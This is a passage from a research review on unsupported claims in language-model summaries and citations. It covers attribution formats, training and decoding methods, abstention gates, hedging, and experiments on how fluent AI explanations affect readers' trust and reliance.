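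*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two systems that answered 13 research questions with citations. One retrieved passages from papers, and the other used a wiki that a language model had compiled from those papers. According to a scoring model, the cited text didn't support 12.1% of the retrieval system's cited claims and 7.1% of the wiki system's. But the wiki system left more claims without citations. If those count as unsupported, the wiki system did worse, with 29.1% of its claims unsupported compared with 22.7% for the retrieval system. The wiki system cited wiki pages, so this check would miss any mistakes the model made when compiling them.

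An early version of the paper reported a rate of 34.1% for the first system because the software had cut short the evidence for nearly all of that system's cited claims before the scoring model received it.

A prompt can also require the model to quote the exact words that support each claim, and ordinary software can then check whether each quotation appears in the source. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both now old, were mostly reliable at quoting evidence from a document. But a genuine quotation may still not support the claim beside it.

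### Separate fields for source and inference

An output format can give inferences a place of their own. The clinic summary might become:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday. | "offline from 9:10 to 11:40 on Tuesday" |
| Source | Staff took bookings by phone. | "Staff took bookings by phone" |
| Source | The supplier had installed an update the night before and is investigating. | "installed an update on Monday night and is investigating" |
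| Inference | The update may have caused the outage. | The outage came the morning after the update. |
| Not given | The cause of the outage | |

The patients' frustration has no row because it has no basis. Someone who wanted only a summary could hide the inference.

Researchers have proposed several formats for marking how claims relate to their sources. *TROVE* (2025) labels each sentence by its relation to the source, such as quotation, compression or inference. One prompt in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) instructs a model to keep every claim but tag those that are uncertain or unsupported. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) specifies a record that links claims to evidence and labels a claim "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05. According to the paper, these labels do not by themselves establish that a source entails a claim.

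A format with separate fields for source claims and guesses helps only if the model puts each claim in the right field. If it enters a guess such as "The update was faulty" as a source claim, the guess looks more reliable than it would in an ordinary sentence.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested a much simpler version of this sorting task. They told four open models to follow any relevant document. Each model then read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The expected responses were "Tokyo" and "context" if the document named Tokyo as the capital, and "Paris" and "knowledge" if the document was about snow. The models gave both expected responses in 92% to 100% of runs, except that one model did so in only 81% to 82% of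 runs in one condition, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer.

The researchers then investigated how the models produced these reports. As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each token that later steps can use. After a model had answered, the researchers deleted the document's stored numbers or replaced them with those of another document. The report never changed, even though the model could quote the new document. Next, they replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. Every report matched the other run.

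In these tests, the models based their decisions on a trace left over from producing the answer, not on a comparison of the answer with the document. A "source" label from such a model may describe how a claim arose, but it isn't a check that the source supports the claim.

Claims in summaries are also harder to sort than claims about capital cities. "The update was faulty" combines an update from the notice with a fault from general knowledge, so neither "context" nor "knowledge" describes it properly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that methods that try to trace an answer from outside the model were close to chance at separating source from memory when the two overlapped. Someone still has to check the "source" rows against the notice.

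### Training with planted guesses

Training on human summaries also teaches a model their unsupported additions. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, instead train small models on pairs of summaries that differ mainly in their support. One is a good summary of a news article, and the other is a copy with planted errors. To make the copy, software finds names and similar terms, and a language model replaces them with false ones. A language model then rewrites one or more sentences and works in details that the article doesn't contain. A pair for the clinic might be:

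- **Preferred:** "The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday, the morning after an update."
- **Rejected:** "The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday after a faulty update, leaving patients frustrated."

The copy keeps most of the original's style, so that the model learns to avoid the additions and doesn't merely learn to prefer one way of writing. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

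−log σ(β[log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))])

where y₁ is the preferred summary and y₂ the rejected one. p is a summary's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.5, controls how far the model moves from the original. At the start p equals p₀, and the expression comes to 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, it falls to 0.41.

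The table shows the average share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judged faithful.

| Parameters | Original model | Trained on good summaries | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the two larger models, the pairs worked no better than good summaries alone. The gain for the smallest model is uncertain because an appendix gives its first two scores as 0.74 and 0.75, which would halve the advantage of the pairs. Even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

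The kind of error planted in the rejected summaries may matter. The smallest model scored 0.71 when they contained only false names, 0.77 when one sentence also had invented detail, and 0.71 again when at least half the sentences did. This suggests that a rejected summary works best when it is nearly faithful, with invented detail in only one sentence, but the smallest model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the differences could be due to chance.

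### Favouring words from the source

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model selects tokens without changing the model itself. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The method adds a bonus to the raw score of each token that appears in the source.

Suppose a model has written "The system went down after the" and is choosing among three words. "Monday" is in the notice, so it gets a bonus of 1.

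| Next word | Score | Probability | Score with bonus | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 2.0 | 51% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Monday | 1.5 | 31% | 2.5 | 55% |
| software | 1.0 | 19% | 1.0 | 12% |

Each word's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all three words. The bonus makes "Monday" the most likely word, but the model would still write "faulty" a third of the time.

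The simplest version gives every source token the same bonus. A second compares the model's predictions with and without the source, and gives a larger bonus when the source changes them more. A third also gives more of the bonus to tokens that seem relevant, based on the model's attention and similarity of meaning.

All three versions favour individual words from the source, but a claim can use only those words and still lack support. The clinic's notice contains every word of "The update took the booking system offline" but doesn't give the update as the cause. The correct phrase "two and a half hours" would get almost no help, because "two", "half" and "hours" aren't in the notice.

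Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three others that also alter token selection. On XSum, the collection of BBC articles, the best version of their method scored 15 to 17 points higher than the best of the others on an automatic 100-point measure of factual consistency, across three models. On CNN/DM the lead was under 3 points. The results tables don't include ordinary token selection, so they don't show how much the method improves on it.

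The method did much worse when the source contradicted what the model had learned. On questions about passages with altered facts, Llama 3 8B was right at most 35% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the best rival. Yet three human annotators rated the third version highest for faithfulness, at 4.31 out of 5 against 4.03 and 3.82 for two rivals. Half the examples they rated came from this same set of questions. These results are hard to reconcile unless the accuracy score missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

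The simplest version took 1.4 seconds per CNN/DM summary, while the third took 10.4. All of them need access to the model's internals, as do detectors that use attention.

### Withholding an answer

Software can also block an answer that seems to lack evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines a prompt that tells the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a separate gate. The gate computes three numbers from 0 to 1:

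- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree.
- P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased.
- C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source.

It then calculates a "support deficit",

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The combined system withholds an answer if either the model abstains or the gate blocks it.

Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. Ten had an answer in the source. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, for example because the answer was missing or two sources disagreed. The table shows the share of all 50 responses that counted as hallucinations.

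| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With both the instruction and the gate in place, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refused one of the ten answerable questions. The instruction caused these refusals, since the gate alone let all ten answers through. For these two models, the combined system did no better than the instruction alone, yet it needed about 22 model calls per question.

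The gate was more useful in a second test, in which 100 questions came with no source. GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to abstain but did so on only 62 of them, whereas the gate blocked all 100 answers. A much simpler program could also have blocked them by checking whether the source was empty.

The gate's main weakness is that it misses consistent guesses. When two sources disagreed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one side and stuck to it, and the gate let 70% of these questions through. In those cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three would have a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

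The clinic's update would pass more easily. If someone asks what caused the outage and the model answers "a faulty update" all three times, A is 1. C is 0.5, because the notice contains "update" but not "faulty". If P is 0.8, the deficit is only 0.23.

A model that refuses whenever it is unsure also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range in published work, it would withhold about 28%. Summaries should lose less, because a model can leave out one doubtful claim and keep the rest.

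### Hedges and actual confidence

A model can also give a doubtful answer and mark it as uncertain. Yona and colleagues call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, which they define by how consistently the model would answer if asked again. If its answers would often conflict, its confidence is low, even if the wording is firm. Current models do poorly by this standard and typically sound confident even when their confidence is low.

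*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also cites several findings that models' hedges don't reliably track their internal confidence. *Saying More Than They Know* found about twice as much "performed" hesitancy in text by language models as in text by human experts or non-experts. More hedging therefore doesn't necessarily give the reader more information.

Training may help a model's wording match its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures a model's confidence in an answer, adds a phrase that reflects it, such as "almost impossible" for a confidence between 10% and 20%, and then trains the model on the hedged answers. Yona and colleagues consider this line of work promising.

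But a perfectly honest hedge would still not show whether a source supports a claim. If a model writes "faulty update" in nine summaries out of ten, it is confident by this definition, and a matching hedge would be something like "very probably". The notice would still give no cause. A summary needs to take both questions into account:

| | Model is confident | Model has doubts |
|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the claim** | State it: "The system was down on Tuesday." | Attribute it: "According to the passage, water has a smell." |
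| **Source does not support it** | Leave the matter open: "The notice gives no cause." | Omit it, as with the patients' frustration. |

Yona and colleagues deal mainly with factual questions that come without a document, so the second row doesn't apply. But they argue that one confidence score isn't enough, because a model's uncertainty can have different causes, such as an ambiguous question or a gap in its knowledge, and the wording should reflect the cause. Someone who reads "The update may have caused the outage" can't tell whether the clinic was unsure, the model's confidence was low, or the notice didn't mention any link between the two events.

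### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the source's relevant facts that the text includes. A common way to combine them is

F₁ = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

which is high only if both are high. Suppose four facts in the clinic's notice matter to readers: the outage and its times, the phone bookings, Monday's update and the investigation.

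| Summary | Precision | Coverage | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic's booking system was offline from 9:10 to 11:40 on Tuesday." | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| The original summary, with its two guesses | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| "The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday, the morning after an update, and the supplier is investigating." | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |

The first summary copies one sentence from the notice, so its precision is perfect. But it omits that patients could have booked by phone and that the supplier is still investigating the problem. F₁ penalises these omissions, though it also ranks the summary with two guesses above this one. A reader who would act on a false cause is better off with the first summary.

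Coverage is usually hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the facts that matter. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoids this problem by using Formula 1 races, whose timing data yield a list of checkable facts for each strategic decision. Models received the data and explained decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and had the lowest F₁ score of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less precise, at 0.82, but covered 0.84 of the facts and had the highest F₁ score.

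The paper's abstract reports the 0.46 but omits that it applies only to Portuguese. In English, grok-4.3 covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best F₁ of the six models, although a content filter had removed about a third of its questions. It came last in Portuguese, but four other models were within 0.04 of it. The more general result is better supported, because ranking the models by precision gave a different order from ranking them by F₁ in all three languages tested.

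When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Some of that fall may be a scoring error, because Santillana reports that failed calls to the scoring model could be recorded as zero coverage.

The scoring also checks only certain types of fact, such as lap numbers and tyre types, so it does not penalise invented causes, which are the additions that matter most here. One model named a driver whom the data did not identify and added that the move had affected the title race, but still got a perfect score for precision.

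Training a model only for precision, the share of its sentences that the source supports, can make it much less useful. In the RAGTruth responses, human annotators found 12.2% of the sentences in models' own words unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. At those rates, a model could raise its precision from about 88% to 98% by copying everything. Pham and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for precision, which rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and copied text grew from 39% of the words to 73%. The answers also contained fewer of the facts that the questions asked for. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 65% of the questions.

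Their own method rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. Each sentence is rewarded separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across the four models and five sets of questions, the method typically cut the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two LLM judges compared whole answers and rated those from the trained models about as good as those from the untrained models.

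## Do fluent explanations make readers believe unsupported claims?

Some unsupported claims remain despite detectors, prompts and training, so it matters how readers respond to them. Someone who reads, without evidence, that the booking system went down "after a faulty update" might believe the stated cause, doubt it or hardly notice it. Psychologists studied how adding a cause affects belief long before language models wrote summaries, and recent experiments have tested how people judge models' answers when they come with explanations.

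### Why an added cause can make a story seem likelier

Two claims can both be true only if each of them is true. For any claims A and B, therefore,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

By the conjunction rule, each guess added to a summary makes it less likely to be true, even though the guess improves the story. Suppose the clinic's notice is accurate, so the system was certainly down. If there is a 70% chance that a faulty update caused the outage, a summary that adds this cause has a 70% chance of being true. If there is also a 50% chance that patients were frustrated, whatever the cause, a summary that includes both guesses has a 35% chance of being true.

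People often think a claim is more likely to be true when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

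Linda's politics fit her description but don't explain her job. In other experiments, the added detail was a possible cause, as in the clinic summary. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. Of these students, 58% wrongly said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. They then gave the age to an unrelated man, Mr G., which broke the link between age and illness without changing how common either was, and the error rate fell to 29%.

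Those students could compare the two versions, but someone who reads a summary sees only one. Tversky and Kahneman also ran experiments in which each person saw a single version. In one, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by likelihood. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this above drug addiction. When that finding also said he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction, even though he could have killed for other reasons.

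The table shows geometric mean estimates from three comparisons of the same kind. The people who judged the break in relations were attending a forecasting congress, and most were professional analysts.

| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
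| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation starts from the way the probability of a cause and its effect breaks down:

P(cause and effect) = P(cause) × P(effect | cause)

People naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, P(effect | cause), but give too little weight to how likely the cause is, P(cause). An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a break in relations, and this raises their estimate of the chance that both would happen. A reader of the clinic summary may think that a faulty update would certainly bring down a booking system, without asking how likely it is that the update was faulty.

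The clinic's outage happened, so adding a cause can't make it more likely. But a reader may treat the cause as support for the story, when it is one more claim that could be false. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer whose guess at a motive can strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though it lowers the chance that the whole account is true.

Tversky and Kahneman found that an added motive or cause worked best if it explained the event well, was fairly likely by itself, and would not have occurred to people anyway. A faulty update meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because failed updates are a familiar reason for computers to stop working. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. The effect might be smaller for the clinic too.

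Critics have argued that some of these answers aren't errors. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and a story with a motive is more plausible. People might also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested several such readings. In one experiment, they avoided the word "probable" and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours came up in 20 rolls of a die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that could appear only if a shorter one on the list appeared too. In another experiment, doctors ranked the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lungs might have. On average across the problems, 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one above the unusual one alone. Nearly all the doctors who were asked said they had understood that the patient could have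 other symptoms too.

How often people make this error depends on the task and their training. Only 56% made it when asked which statement about Linda they would bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the combination as more probable, compared with 82% of untrained students. Asking how many people out of a given number fit each description, rather than asking for a probability, also makes the error much less common. But readers of a summary are rarely prompted to think about numbers.

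### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

People can also find an explanation satisfying when it explains nothing. In a 2008 study, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the result. Some explanations also included irrelevant information about the brain. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which doesn't explain why it happens. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included such information, but the 48 experts did not.

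*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. Brain information again raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Participants rated good explanations only a little higher than bad ones, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Other replications have had mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that most attempts to reproduce the early findings on brain explanations and brain images had failed. In their experiments, whether people found a neuroscience study convincing depended on whether its result matched what they already believed. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists reviews and studies that failed to reproduce the effect of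 images. The evidence for an effect of brain explanations is stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect among laypeople.

But the effect varies with the example. Väth and colleagues also collected ratings of one explanation from 887 biology and biochemistry students over 14 years, and the students rated the good version without brain scans highest.

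People also prefer explanations with more ordinary padding than brain scans. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier research that found a preference for explanations that are longer, include more causes, or add an empty label. A summary that blamed the clinic's outage on "a technical issue" would contain such a label, because the phrase sounds like a cause but conveys little more than that the system wasn't working.

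These studies measured how satisfying or good people found an explanation, but people can like an explanation without believing it. Research on fluency, the ease with which people process a statement, measures belief more directly. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

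Fluency of this kind probably can't explain why a reader would believe one part of a model's summary over another, because a model writes its guesses in the same smooth prose as its supported claims. For example, "after a faulty update" is no easier to read than "after an update". The smooth prose may make readers trust the whole summary a little more, but it doesn't help them find the guesses.

### Trust, belief and reliance

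Experiments on AI answers measure several things that people loosely call trust. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the system, for example by rating "I trust the AI system's outputs" from 1 to 7. Belief is whether they think a particular claim is true, or how likely they think it is. Reliance is how they use the model's answer, such as submitting it as their own.

Trust in AI summaries, belief in a particular claim and reliance on that claim may not go together. A practice manager might have little trust in AI summaries in general but believe this one about the update, because updates have caused trouble before. The manager might then rely on the claim by removing the update, or might phone the supplier first. Someone who thought the claim only 40% likely might also remove the update if doing so was easy and another outage would be very disruptive.

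Appropriate reliance means accepting correct claims and rejecting incorrect ones, so more trust or reliance isn't necessarily better, and an experiment has to include both kinds of claim. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it has persuaded readers without helping them tell the two apart.

### Longer explanations and belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

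The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, taken from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. One of the two gaps they examined, the calibration gap, is the difference between confidence and actual accuracy. With GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The model's own confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

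The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, the same score that researchers use for detectors.

| Model | People who read its explanations | The model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the explanations gave people little idea of which answers were wrong, even though the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about this.

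The discrimination gap is the stronger result, because the choice of questions could explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions that covered each model's full range of confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM2 only 50%. People who based their expectations on easier, everyday questions would have overestimated both models. That would not explain why people rated wrong answers nearly as highly as right ones.

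In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those without reasons, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

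Participants also gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Following the model was therefore reasonable for people who couldn't answer the questions themselves, so the high rate of agreement doesn't show that they were naive.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, so users who matched their confidence to a model's would still tend to be too sure.

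### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary AI system called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, and some with links to sources. The table shows how often people submitted Theta's answer as their own, which was the study's measure of reliance.

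| Theta's answer | Links to sources | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Right | Yes | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | No | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wrong | Yes | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without links, an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. The 4.6-point rise could be chance by itself, but when there were links, an explanation also raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. Across both conditions, explanations raised agreement nearly as much for wrong answers (from 73% to 80%) as for right ones (from about 70% to 79%).

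When answers had no links, participants rated how well the explanations justified them almost the same for wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) as for right ones (5.52). Explanations also made people more confident in wrong answers and less curious about them. About 65% wrote a follow-up question when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, compared with 28% when it included one.

In this experiment, how often people agreed with Theta overstates how much they relied on it. Kim and colleagues used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most people leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's. This is probably why, without explanations or links, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The difference in agreement between answers with and without explanations is more informative than the overall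 level of agreement, because people's prior opinions were the same in both cases.

People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. The difference suggests that many readers check whether an explanation makes sense, but the comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't assign the inconsistencies at random.

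That kind of check wouldn't help with the clinic summary, because a faulty update is consistent with everything else in it.

### Useful-looking answers with weak citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search engines in early 2023. Human raters first judged how fluent and useful each answer seemed, then checked whether its citations supported it. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers still scored about 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and usefulness.

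| Search engine | Fluency, out of 5 | Usefulness, out of 5 | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat's answers seemed the most fluent and useful, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Liu and colleagues report a nearly perfect inverse correlation (−0.96) between usefulness and citation accuracy, but they compared only four search engines, whose usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 points.

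The correlation also doesn't show that raters liked unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. The citations supported the text, but raters had good reason to mark such an answer down because it didn't address the question. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask raters whether they believed the answers they rated more highly.

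### Arguments for an answer, and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, plus a fixed payment.

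The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full chain of reasoning, and the third a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
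|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

An argument for the answer raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, with a rise of 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 points for wrong ones. With the full reasoning, acceptance rose by 14.6 points for right answers and didn't rise for wrong ones. On these figures, both kinds of explanation helped people judge the answers, at least slightly. The figures therefore only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

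The last column adds to the confusion. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the answers were wrong, this is

false trust = w / (w + r)

where w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted and r the share of right answers. For an argument in favour, that gives 58.0/(58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. With no explanation it is 54.2/(54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. So false trust can fall while people accept more wrong answers, as long as their acceptance of right answers rises faster.

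The group with no explanation did worst by this measure. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that reasoning and one-sided arguments "significantly increased" false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge in a footnote that the group with no explanation had the highest rate, and suggest that its members knew too little to judge an answer given without one.

Showing people arguments for and against each answer gave the most promising result. Judging by the percentages, this group and the group with no explanation each had 24 people rather than 25, and each made 192 judgements. Each group accepted 110 answers, but the people who saw both sides accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. If the arguments against had simply made people more suspicious, they would have accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

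A difference of seven answers is small, though. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is around seven percentage points, and it would be larger if it accounted for each person making several judgements. The rise from 54% to 58% with one-sided arguments and the fall to 47% with two-sided ones could therefore both be due to chance, and the results include no significance tests. It would take a larger experiment to confirm either effect.

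People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They said one-sided arguments helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for full reasoning, even though the one-sided arguments came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer. Among people who saw the full reasoning, those who found it helpful on a given problem accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. The researchers didn't control who found what helpful, but people who feel they understand an answer are not necessarily better at judging it.

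### From explained answers to speculative summaries

The studies by Steyvers, Kim and Palod and their colleagues all tested explanations of answers. Participants knew they had to judge whether an answer was right, and the explanation was evidence for or against it. In the clinic summary, however, the explanation is itself the unsupported claim. Liu and colleagues checked whether sources supported what the AI had written, but they asked how useful the answers seemed, not whether readers believed them. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on causes and motives are closer to the clinic summary because they added a speculative cause to an event. But participants had no source document and had to estimate probabilities, which few readers of a summary do.

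These differences could make a speculative summary more or less convincing than an explained answer. Someone who only wants to know what happened at the clinic has no financial reason to be suspicious, unlike participants who earn money for spotting errors. But a single word such as "faulty" is too short to benefit from the effect of length.

A direct test would compare summaries that differ only in the unsupported addition. One group could read that the system "was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday, the morning after an update", and another that it was down "after a faulty update". A third group could read the plain version plus an equally long detail that the notice does support, such as the phone bookings, to show whether any effect comes from the stated cause or from the extra detail. None of the studies above made this comparison.

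Such a test would need to measure what readers believe and how they would act, as well as whether they trust the summary. Researchers could measure belief by asking readers how likely it is that the update caused the outage. They could measure reliance by asking readers to choose between removing the update at once and waiting for the supplier. They should also ask whether the clinic's notice gave a cause, because a reader might doubt that the update caused the outage but still wrongly think that the clinic had blamed it.

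## Do labels, citations and highlights help readers judge better?

Because readers struggle to spot unsupported claims, designers have tried to help them with coloured marks, links to sources, hedges, notes about where an answer came from, and warnings. An aid works if readers reject more unsupported claims without rejecting more supported ones. Many experiments measured only how much people trusted the answer or the system, which doesn't show whether they judged the claims better.

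### Highlights

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with 104 employees of a technology company. The researchers wrote one answer about films Beyoncé had acted in, deliberately made about half of it wrong, and showed it beside a Wikipedia paragraph. Participants rated the plain answer first, then six coloured versions. Some versions shaded all the text from red (unsupported) to green (supported), some marked only the weak parts, and some added numerical scores.

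Trust in the system rose from 2.6 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.2 and 3.6 for the six coloured versions. People also found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy with three of those versions.
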